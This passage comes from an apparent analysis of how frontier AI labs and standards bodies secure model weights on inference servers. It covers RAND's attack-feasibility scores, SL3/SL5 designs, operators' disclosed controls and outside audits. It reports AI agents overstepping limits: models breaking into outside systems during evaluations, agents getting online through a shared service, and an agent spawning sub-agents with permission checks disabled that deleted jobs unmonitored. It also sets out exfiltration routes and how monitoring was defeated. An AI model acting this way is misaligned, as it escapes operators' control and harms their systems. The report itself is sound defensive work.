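| Sending a prompt that makes the server run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Gaining more rights after a break-in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Compromising outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Partly |
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Partly |
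| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Partly |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Reaching sensitive machines physically | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Imitating the model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | No |

A smaller attack surface only partly protects against attackers who trick or bribe staff, because it limits what an attacker can do with a staff member's access but doesn't stop the attacker from getting it.

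An OC2 attacker has few good options apart from exploiting known flaws and tricking staff, so closing interfaces and removing faulty features blocks much of what it can do. An OC5 attacker who finds the serving machines well protected can still turn to staff, suppliers or other copies of the weights, each with an estimated chance of success above 80%. The scores therefore support shrinking the attack surface against every class of attacker, but an operator facing a state probably can't rely on this alone.

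Recorded cases support some of the scores. The weights that leaked from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral came from copies outside the machines that served customers. Researchers also later found many flaws in vLLM and SGLang, so the score of 4 for crime syndicates exploiting machine-learning software seems reasonable.

### What the scores can establish

Experts can know of attacks that are missing from incident records. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They could account for these attacks when scoring a vector without revealing details.

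The experts' scores varied little for ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing logins, which a smaller attack surface mainly addresses. They varied much more for side-channel attacks, physical break-ins and supply-chain attacks. The experts also agreed more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about OC4 and OC5.

Attacks specific to AI were an exception, because most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible they were. Two of these attacks, exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and sending prompts that make a server run code, are among the most direct threats to an inference engine. RAND marked all the AI-specific scores as liable to change very quickly. For example, the score of 1 for amateurs who exploit machine-learning software may already be too low if an AI tool can find the flaw for them.

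The scores don't show how much a particular defence reduces the risk. The experts assessed a company with basic protection, but not the same company with its debuggers removed and its administrative interfaces closed. Even if they had, the score might not have changed, because a fall from 79% to 61% leaves it at 4.

An operator cannot multiply the scores to get the chance of a complete theft, because the steps depend on each other and a vector counts as successful even if it brings the attacker only part of the way. Low scores can also be falsely reassuring. If an attack has a 30% chance of success (a score of 2), ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

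It is hard to check whether the scores are accurate. Testing a forecaster who often says "70%" requires many such forecasts with known outcomes, and few thefts of weights are known. More incident reports would help, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends that the US government require them through its purchasing rules.

The scoring process could also have affected the results, because experts who saw a tentative score before commenting may have stayed close to it. RAND warns that the scores may be too low overall, because the experts could not assess techniques that only attackers know about.

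### Rules for reaching the weights

RAND describes the key theme of SL3 as aggressively reducing the attack surface. It cites security researcher Mark Dowd's view that, if an attacker is persistent, the attack surface itself is the weakness and the discovery of a particular bug in it is "just a detail".

Three of SL3's rules concern what it calls permitted interfaces:

- Authorised users may work with the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder.
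- Any code that accesses the weights should have a minimal attack surface and offer only simple forms of access. It should use as little outside code as possible, and only code that is well established and highly trusted.
- Users should not interact with the model in ways that bypass monitoring or other constraints.

The first rule is practical because few tasks require reading all the weights. A customer needs the model's answers, and a researcher may need only its activations, so an interface can return those and nothing else.

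The second rule is much harder to follow with today's inference engines. Even if an operator moves vLLM's web server and media decoders into separate processes, the process that runs the model still depends on PyTorch and a lot of other third-party code. Following the rule fully would probably require a smaller engine written for the purpose.

The third rule may conflict with safety testing. Evaluators sometimes need a replica of the model with its filters switched off, and the rule, read strictly, would forbid that. The operator could instead allow the replica, give it its own monitoring, and treat the evaluators' interface as another permitted interface.

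At SL4, some of these protections move into hardware. RAND calls for specialised hardware at every external interface and hardware limits on output rate, which an intruder who controls the server's software could not simply switch off.

### The 2026 priorities survey

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked a later group of experts where the field should put its effort. The team included staff from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. They interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. Participants ranked areas of work by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness.

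A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about incidents and controlling what AI agents may do. Using enclaves to protect weights, code and data ranked fourth, and developing a specialised hardware module to protect weights from physical tampering ranked eighth.

Neither enclaves nor the weight module was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. That list began with a library of security resources, specifications for simulated attacks, and incident response plans. The participants seem to have considered hardware protection valuable but expensive compared with shared documents and procedures.

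Removing software from serving machines did not appear among the ten most important areas. The omission is weak evidence against doing so, because participants were choosing areas that needed new investment and coordination. Removing an unused debugger, for example, is established practice, and an operator can do it without a national programme.

Gekker and colleagues disclose several conflicts of interest. Irregular sells simulated attacks, security assessments and audits, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two senior members of the team, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. Specifications for simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness and auditing protocols ranked seventh for importance, so Irregular could profit if others follow these recommendations. Another team member co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools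 for monitoring AI agents.

RAND told the paper's independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for features of the method that could favour the companies. The disclosure does not list enclaves or the weight module among the recommendations that match Irregular's services, so the conflict matters less for those two rankings.

The survey is also not fully independent of the earlier RAND report. Lahav and Sella Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, helped write both. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, contributed to both and to the SL5 Standard. If the same experts hold the same views two years later, that adds little evidence that the views are correct.

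### Three designs compared

*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published by RAND in August 2026, lists 262 controls, or specific security requirements, for reaching SL3. It adapts them from SP 800-53, a general catalogue of controls published by the US standards institute NIST. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects that an organisation can introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

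The SL5 Standard also starts from SP 800-53 but assumes a far stronger attacker. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard's first draft has 43 controls and concentrates on those that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

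RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes the third design, a new kind of facility that only runs trained models and is intended to be secure against the most advanced states.

The table compares the three designs. The SL3 entries on software, connections and entry come from RAND's 2024 outline of that level.

| | SL3 list | SL5 Standard's Weight Enclaves | Secure inference data centres |
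|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Organised criminals and insiders | Top-priority state operations | The most advanced states |
| What software may run? | Ordinary systems, with as little code as possible touching the weights | Only tested and signed programs | Fixed, purpose-built software |
| What may connect? | Approved interfaces, which can include a public service | No outside network; a capped connection to the developer's isolated network | One-way data links |
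| Who may enter? | Authorised staff, in a guarded or locked building | Two people with the highest internal clearance; others need an escort | Very few people |
| What work becomes impossible? | Free access to the weights | Serving the public directly; writing code next to the weights | Work that needs frequent software changes or normal network access |

A Weight Enclave is an isolated network zone for all work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and inference. It sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Staff and AI systems can develop and test software on the larger network, but a program may enter the enclave only after it has passed security tests and been cryptographically signed. This rules out notebooks and other interactive coding tools inside the enclave.

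The larger network also has confined machines for code that nobody has fully reviewed. A powerful model can run inside the enclave and write code for an experiment, and that code then runs on one of these machines. An evaluation harness that followed the same rule would keep the model's weights inside the enclave and the code the model writes for a test outside it.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that signatures alone don't prevent composition attacks, in which an intruder combines several approved operations to send out data that no single operation would reveal. Suppose one approved program copies a block of memory and another sends a block to the host. Each may be harmless in normal use, but together they could send out the weights. One possible defence is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to merge operations into larger programs that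 reviewers check as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either approach will work for training and research.

Hardware limits how much data can leave each Weight Enclave, but the draft doesn't give a number. To stay under the limit, an operator could remove the model's reasoning before sending an answer or combine many results into a summary. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves may not connect directly to one another over a network.

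This could prevent developers from training one model across several sites, because the sites normally have to exchange large updates throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative alternative for some kinds of training, which is to carry updates between sites once a day. They ask for other ideas and say that evidence could change the requirement.

Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow someone else in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside. The draft also questions whether a private company can vet staff well enough to withstand a state without government help.

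The SL5 Standard's main limitation for operators is that it does not allow any publicly accessible system on its network. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to do much of their work inside the developer's own research programme, so they designed the standard mainly for that use. A developer that also wanted to sell access to the same model would need another copy outside that network, and attackers could concentrate on that copy.

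### One-way links and formal proofs

A one-way data link, or data diode, physically lets data travel in only one direction. A simple version uses an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who controls the receiving computer can't send anything back over the link, whatever software they install, because that end has no transmitter.

A data centre that serves a model still has to receive requests and send replies. It can use a separate one-way link for each, with a small, carefully checked program at each end. Most administrative tools would not work over these links because the tools need a continuous exchange in both directions. Even an ordinary internet connection needs the receiver to confirm that data has arrived.

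The two links don't prevent every attack. A hostile request could exploit a flaw in the model's software, and the compromised software could then hide weights in its replies. Since the attacker can read the replies and send further requests, the attacker and the software can still communicate slowly over the links. The facility therefore also needs a limit on outgoing data and strict rules for message format.

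RAND proposes using formal methods to check the most important components and the rules for passing data between parts of the facility. Engineers describe mathematically what a component must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input, whereas testing can cover only some inputs. For example, they could prove that a gateway never forwards a message longer than 4 kilobytes, even if an attacker sends it malformed data.

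A proof covers only the property the engineers wrote down, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as described. The gateway could obey the length rule and still pass a short message containing a stolen encryption key. Proofs also become much harder as programs grow, which is a good reason to leave out every unnecessary feature. An operator could realistically prove something about a small gateway, but hardly about all of vLLM.

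RAND says operators could build these data centres with proven technologies. But it recommends that they start with detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim is a judgement about feasibility, not a result from a working facility. RAND also accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

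### Whether added controls are enough

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, a RAND researcher, and Young, a consultant, argue against securing ordinary systems by adding controls. They used STPA, a safety engineering method, to design an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. They started with the losses the data centre had to avoid, instead of a list of threats, and sketched the steps of its work. They then removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary, set limits on the remaining parts, and repeated the process.

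The result resembles RAND's secure inference data centre, with fixed software, custom equipment, no ordinary networking and few people on site. Users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young conclude that the alternative, a general-purpose system with added controls, "has limited upside".

Their slides state this conclusion without a detailed argument, but an example with invented numbers shows why it could be right. Suppose a server has 100 components, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that only the attacker knows. The chance that at least one component has such a flaw is 63%. For a purpose-built server with ten components of the same quality, the chance is just under 10%. Added controls may make a flaw harder to exploit, but they leave most of the components in place. According to RAND's 2024 scores, OC5 attackers have a more than 80% chance of using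 unknown flaws on a large scale.

The case for the SL3 list is that operators can use it now. Developers already have large data centres full of ordinary servers, and they need to keep serving customers while they improve security. A facility where delays are acceptable and the software never changes could not replace a commercial chat service. The controls also fit rules that many organisations know. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US government contractors already have to implement SP 800-53.

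Differences in the assumed attacker explain part of the disagreement. SL3 assumes an attacker with up to $1 million to spend, and SL5 assumes one with up to $1 billion. Both sides could be right if the controls are good enough against the first attacker but inadequate against the second.

The SL5 Standard and the purpose-built data centre both assume the strongest attacker, so the differences between them reflect a real disagreement. Thiergart and colleagues use SP 800-53 because it is well tested and familiar to organisations with high security needs. They add strict controls to a system that still supports training, research and regular software updates. If Comer and Young are right, the flexibility needed for that work may leave too many openings for a top-priority state operation to exploit.

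A general catalogue may not be enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier AI data centres are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. The SL5 Standard's additions support this view because they require chip features that current accelerators lack. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host processor's enclave for some of their protection, and that commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attack.

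The purpose-built design also has a weakness, because it protects a model only after training. The developer still needs a secure place to train the model and a secure way to move it. An attacker who steals or alters the weights during training would not need to break into the data centre. The Weight Enclaves also cover training, but using them may make some training impractical.

A developer could combine the approaches by using SL3 controls for its public models and a purpose-built facility for a more dangerous model that only a few customers need. The expensive facility adds little protection against theft if the same weights are also held under SL3 controls, because an attacker can steal them there instead.

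How long the SL3 controls will take is also uncertain. RAND (2024) listed priorities such as hardened interfaces, enclaves and fewer authorised people, and said that developers could implement all of them within a year but had not widely done so. The new estimate of six to 12 months likewise describes what RAND considers feasible, rather than what it predicts companies will do.

### Whether the effort is misdirected

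Some critics might accept that these designs would work but argue that they protect against the wrong threat. An attacker could instead recruit an insider, imitate the model through its public interface or wait for an open model of similar quality.

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An engineer with permission to copy the weights can steal them without an exposed port or a flaw in vLLM. But the number of people who have that permission depends partly on the design. If engineers can reach the weights only through a narrow interface, a bribed engineer can't simply copy the file, and neither can an outsider who has stolen that engineer's login. RAND recommends restricting interfaces partly for this reason. A narrow interface offers less protection against the few people who maintain it or can change its rules, which is why the SL5 Standard requires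 two people to approve sensitive operations.

Imitation is a stronger objection, because a smaller serving surface does not prevent it. In 2024, RAND scored even OC5 attackers' chance of success at only 40% to 60%, but US agencies have since accused six companies of imitating American models on an industrial scale. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives for imitation and that governments may need broader policies.

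Protecting the weights of a public model is useful because a thief would get the exact model immediately, while training an imitation takes time and computing power and may produce a worse model. The protection would have little value if imitations were as good as the original. Outsiders can't imitate a model that the developer uses only internally, because they can't collect its answers. Protecting weights is therefore most useful for unreleased models, followed by public models that are hard to imitate well.

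An attacker might also steal the research behind a model and use it to train a new one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing this knowledge among teams so that few people know all of it. Research is harder to protect than weights in one respect, because an engineer can remember an important idea but not a trillion numbers. But a thief with the idea still needs data and computing power to train a model.

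The objection about open models depends on how far they lag behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode published as an article, reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. By this estimate, an attacker who stole the weights of a new American model would gain about half a year.

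That half-year could still matter. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have an equally good one within months. In the meantime, defenders can fix software flaws that such a model would find. The lag in a particular dangerous skill may also be longer than the average lag across many tests.

If open models lag by only a short time, the defender's task is also easier, because the protection doesn't have to last forever. If an egress limit makes a theft take more than 200 days, open models may have caught up by the time the thief has a complete copy. The developer would then have to protect each new model only for its first six or seven months, when its weights are most valuable.

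## What operators say they have built

The data-centre designs from RAND and the SL5 Task Force are still mostly unbuilt. Operators describe servers that already hold valuable weights, but only briefly, partly because a full account would help an attacker. They rarely explain which programs run on the same servers as the weights, and most of their documents mix finished work with plans.

### Anthropic's roadmap of October 2026

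In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic reported that staff had built prototype environments with extreme security rules and run workloads in them to learn how much the rules would reduce productivity. The update gives no figure for the reduction. The team put little effort into equally strict physical security. It also listed the controls such an environment needs and has begun putting them into production.

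Anthropic now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". In May, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The two statements may be compatible, since isolating some inference servers is a much smaller job than isolating a whole company's research.

A second prototype checks whether answers from production servers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic so that machines later in the path can detect changes. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. They mainly protect against tampering, and an intruder who controls the engine and its signing key could still hide stolen data in an answer and sign it.

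Anthropic's largest promise is to harden its internal systems broadly by 1 July 2027, which it will count as achieved if it completes "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building its own data centres and running more of its software on bare-metal servers. Anthropic redacted parts of the public roadmap to avoid informing attackers, so outsiders will find it hard to verify whether it has met the hardening goal. All full-time employees and the board can read the full text.

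### Changes in place by August 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after its models broke into outside systems during evaluations, lists measures that the company had already taken. Most date from a hardening effort that began in April. Several of them shrink the attack surface directly:

- Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. A crash reporter or package manager on such a cluster can't contact the internet unless someone has allowed it.
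- Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights.
- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. An intruder on the private network can then no longer rely on an open port accepting any caller, which was the weakness in several vLLM and SGLang flaws.
- Anthropic retired old configurations and some shared internal services. OpenAI's agents had used a shared service to get online.

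The value of the first measure depends on its exceptions, e.g. for monitoring or storage, and Anthropic has not published them.

The list also includes more monitoring of individual host machines, which may add software next to the weights. The post doesn't specify whether that software is a small exporter or an agent with broad rights.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its earlier projects. Most had done so by early summer. But the company concedes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

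Anthropic's new rules for cyber evaluations call for a hardened sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's interface. The keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, and evaluators must verify the configuration before each evaluation. A harness set up this way contains neither the model weights nor valuable credentials. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally and has resumed external cyber evaluations under them.

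### The ten controls on weights

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic published a fuller list of ten "notable" controls that protect the weights of its stronger models. The table's last column matches each control to the four steps of a theft.

| Control | What it does | Step it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow transfers out of sensitive environments | Get out |
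| Two-person approval | A second employee has to approve a request for access to weights | Read |
| Binary allowlisting | Employees' devices run only approved programs | Get in |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Get in |
| Device authorisation | Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | Get in |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | Get out |
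| Short sessions | Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | Spread |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity | Spread |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and looks for anomalies | All, by detection |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials | Spread |

Six of the ten controls restrict who may do something, from which device or place, or what employees' computers may run. None of them restricts what a serving machine contains. Allowlisting comes closest, but the description covers only employee devices, so it gives no reason to think that an inference server would block an unapproved program. Anthropic may well have such a rule among its unpublished controls.

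The same report explains why Anthropic dropped the lists of required controls from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier editions attached a list to each safety level, including ASL-3, the level for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found the lists too rigid. The current policy, version 3, keeps the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The company can now replace a weak control without amending the policy, but outsiders have no fixed list to hold it to.

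Anthropic's goal also excludes important attackers: states that target it specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This probably includes many of the engineers who maintain the serving stack, whatever their skill. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to resist insiders with significant access.

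Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186 pages, the report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers can't tell, for example, whether the egress limit has a known gap. The report also lists three trends that make protection harder, one of which is that the attack surface grows as Anthropic brings new computing capacity online at providers whose security varies.

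ai.rud.is also describes an accident that the report discloses. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Neither the employee's use nor the extra agents were covered by monitoring, so staff noticed only because the jobs had vanished. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Still, the case illustrates how a forgotten setting can undo a control that looks sound on a list.

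### The first ASL-3 measures

Most of these controls come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which announced more than 100 new controls and described a few in detail. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also reported that it protects its software supply chain by signing code changes, adding extra reviews and verifying signatures in its build pipeline.

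Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and experimental. Their first benefit was that staff had to find out where data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights before someone noticed. The February 2026 list no longer uses the word "preliminary", but it gives no limit in bytes per second, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

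The 2025 document also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the next steps, so some staff or systems were exempt from some controls at launch. Anthropic requires companies that serve its models in their own environments to have equivalent controls. This matters because customers can reach its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, as the February report shows.

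### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the 3 September release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, says the model received this rating because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For models rated Critical, OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

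Given this rating, the operator of a serving stack has to protect the weights from outsiders and also assume that the model itself could get through the software around it if it had the right tools. Tools left on a machine for engineers could be useful to the model.

OpenAI introduced stricter measures while Astra was still in development. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection and encryption of weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment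 throughout training.

These are categories of measures. "Restricted tool access" might mean that OpenAI removed debuggers from the inference servers, or only that the model could call fewer tools during tests. The wording fits the second reading at least as well. "Encryption of weights" presumably covers only storage and transfer. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondhand summary, mentions encryption for both, as well as approval by several people, but gives too little detail to settle the question.

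Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly sets targets. Its 2025 versions match each dangerous capability to one of RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Readers can infer from a target level which attackers Google is preparing for, but not which tools its engineers have removed from a server.

### Servers that nobody can log in to

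Two large systems outside the frontier laboratories go much further in removing operators' access. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It runs on Apple's own chips with a cut-down operating system. Apple left out remote shells, interactive debugging, general-purpose logging and the general tools that administrators normally use to inspect a running server.

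A Private Cloud Compute server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and cannot add code while running. Several common inference engines compile new code on the processor during operation, which this restriction prevents. Apple wrote its own machine-learning software for the service.

Apple publishes a record of each production software image, and a user's device sends requests only to servers that can prove they run a recorded image. Outside researchers can download the images, run them in a virtual environment and earn up to $1 million for reporting serious flaws. Apple has disclosed far more about its serving software than any frontier laboratory has.

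Apple promises customers that nobody, including its own staff, will be able to read their requests. The measures behind this promise also help protect weights, because the process that reads a request also holds the model. But Apple makes no comparable public promise about model theft, and researchers looking for ways to expose user data may pay less attention to ways of copying weights. The service also has a narrower function than a frontier laboratory's public interface, which has to support many models and customers' own tools.

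Most of the virtual machines that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out run on its Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software. Separate cards handle networking, storage and management, so the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, can be very small. AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. AWS engineers maintain the hosts through a limited set of commands, and the system authenticates and logs each use.

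Nitro stops the cloud company's staff from taking the weights, but not the customer's own staff. A developer that rents a Nitro machine can install a shell, a debugger and a notebook server on it, and anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can use them. Apple's method closes both gaps because Apple runs both the hardware and the service. To do the same on rented machines, a developer would have to combine Nitro, or something like it, with its own stripped-down image.

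### Finding faults from approved measurements

Without a shell, engineers have to decide in advance what they might want to know. On Apple's servers, only structured logs and measurements that reviewers have already approved can leave the machine. For an inference server, the approved data might include error codes, memory use, temperature, queue length and the software version. Free text is riskier because an error message may contain part of a user's prompt or, as with the flaws in Triton and vLLM, a memory address.

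Suppose one server starts to produce garbled answers. An automatic check takes it out of service and restarts it from a clean image, and other machines take over its work. If the fault appeared on many machines after an update, the operator returns to the previous version. Customers may notice little in either case, so losing the debugger need not slow recovery much.

Explaining the fault takes longer. The engineers look for a pattern in the approved measurements, then try to reproduce the fault on a test machine with full debugging tools and a model not worth stealing. If that fails, they have to add a measurement, get it approved, install a new image and wait for the fault to return. In an invented example, writing the change takes half a day, review one day, installation another day and the wait two days. Each added measurement then takes four and a half days, so a fault that needs three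 of them takes about two weeks to explain, where an engineer with a debugger on the live machine might have needed an afternoon.

Test machines can't reproduce faults that appear only with thousands of accelerators, a particular defective chip or the real weights. The real weights, for example, can have unusual values that cause rounding errors a dummy model never triggers. For these cases, an operator could keep a small, equally protected replica with the real weights and let a few engineers debug it under supervision, but this would bring back some of the risk that stripping the servers removed.

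Attackers can also use approved logs to send data out. If each of 10,000 servers may send 200 bytes of measurements a second, the total is 2 megabytes a second, or about 173 gigabytes a day. Hostile code that filled those fields with weights could send out a terabyte in about six days. Operators can reduce this by combining measurements from many machines before they leave the zone, rounding numbers, and counting logs towards the egress limit.

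### Serving code that changes every day

A frontier laboratory can use fixed server images even if it changes its serving code daily to support a new model, fix a fault or save computing time. A build system can produce and sign a new image every day, and servers can replace the old one in stages. Engineers lose the ability to edit a live machine, which an intruder would also want.

Review is harder because a second person can read one change a week carefully, but dozens a day encourage quick approval. In 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes and reserving extra human review for sensitive code. This saves reviewers time, but a flaw in the reviewing model could affect every change it approves. Publishing each image, as Apple does, would expose the engine's trade secrets, so a laboratory would more likely keep the record private and show it to an auditor.

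One practical arrangement is to divide the software by how often it changes. The operating system, drivers and logging rules could stay fixed for weeks and have no shell. The inference engine would arrive each day as a signed package with its accelerator code already compiled, and it could not alter the layer beneath it. A mistake in a daily release could still endanger the weights, but it couldn't quietly re-enable logins or raise the egress limit.

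This would suit servers that run released models. It fits research poorly because researchers often want to change the engine several times an hour and inspect its internal values. They would need separate machines and preferably less valuable models. Anthropic's prototype environments could provide the best evidence on this question if the company published how much each restriction slowed its staff.

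### What law and codes require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirement also applies to developers that don't sign. The European Commission gained the power to enforce that requirement in August 2026.

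Signatories have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The Code lists measures for "unreleased" weights, meaning weights that the public can't download, even if millions of people use the model through an interface. Developers should keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit.

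The provisions on interfaces are close to RAND's advice on permitted interfaces, and bear most directly on serving machines:

- Only the software and people that need access to the weights should have it. The developer enforces this with multi-factor login and audits it at least every six months.
- A security team reviews any software interface that can reach the weights for flaws and leaks, or the developer uses automated reviews as strict as those for its other highly sensitive code.
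- Developers harden these interfaces against theft, e.g. by limiting the rate of output.
- As few people as possible have access through an interface that has not been hardened.

A forgotten debugging endpoint that can export weights would be hard to reconcile with the first two provisions. But the Code does not ban debuggers or shells by name, and a signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. Developers give the EU's AI Office detailed reports but may shorten and redact the versions they publish.

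California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law prescribes no particular control, so a developer could comply while leaving debugging tools on its servers, provided its framework was accurate.

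But the developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules give the companies' accounts somewhat more weight than ordinary marketing. They do little to make the accounts specific, because a vague promise is easier to keep and the law allows redactions that protect security or trade secrets.

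### Outside reviews and what they covered

Few outsiders have examined the machines that serve frontier models and published the result. The reviews on record cover related matters:

| Review | Scope | Serving machines that hold weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 audits | General security controls and their management | In part at most; no public detail |
| Audits of Anthropic's first ASL-3 design | Planned controls | Probably in part; findings unpublished |
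| METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report | The section on automated research | No |
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | Oversight of internal AI use | No |
| NCC Group's review of Nitro, 2023 | The design behind AWS's claims about staff access | The hosts, but not customers' software |
| Public inspection of Private Cloud Compute | Apple's software images | Yes, mainly for flaws that expose user data |

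Anthropic says the ASL-3 audits revealed important improvements to the design, but it has not published what the auditors found or whether they tested the finished system. METR (2026) reviewed only the risks from automated research, so its findings should not count as support for the ten weight controls in the same Risk Report.

METR's other test came closer to an attack. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar exercise against a serving cluster would be more informative than another list of controls. Anthropic hires penetration testers to simulate attacks on its systems, but it doesn't publish how often they succeed.

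The security company NCC Group reviewed the design of AWS's Nitro and found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims. AWS commissioned the review, and a design review can miss mistakes in the finished product. Apple's arrangement is better in one respect, because researchers can choose what to examine without asking Apple first.

Pressure has also come from politicians. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that Anthropic began checking its evaluation records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The incidents happened in another company's test environment, so they are weak evidence about the serving clusters.

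The operators' accounts have some value as evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credited the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, presuming that it had not silently left out the worst. Admissions such as the one about unmonitored agents are more credible than claims of strength because they damage the company that makes them. In August, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review of its evaluation incidents with METR. The October roadmap includes a commitment to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, but it doesn't specify whether those evaluators could inspect a production inference server.
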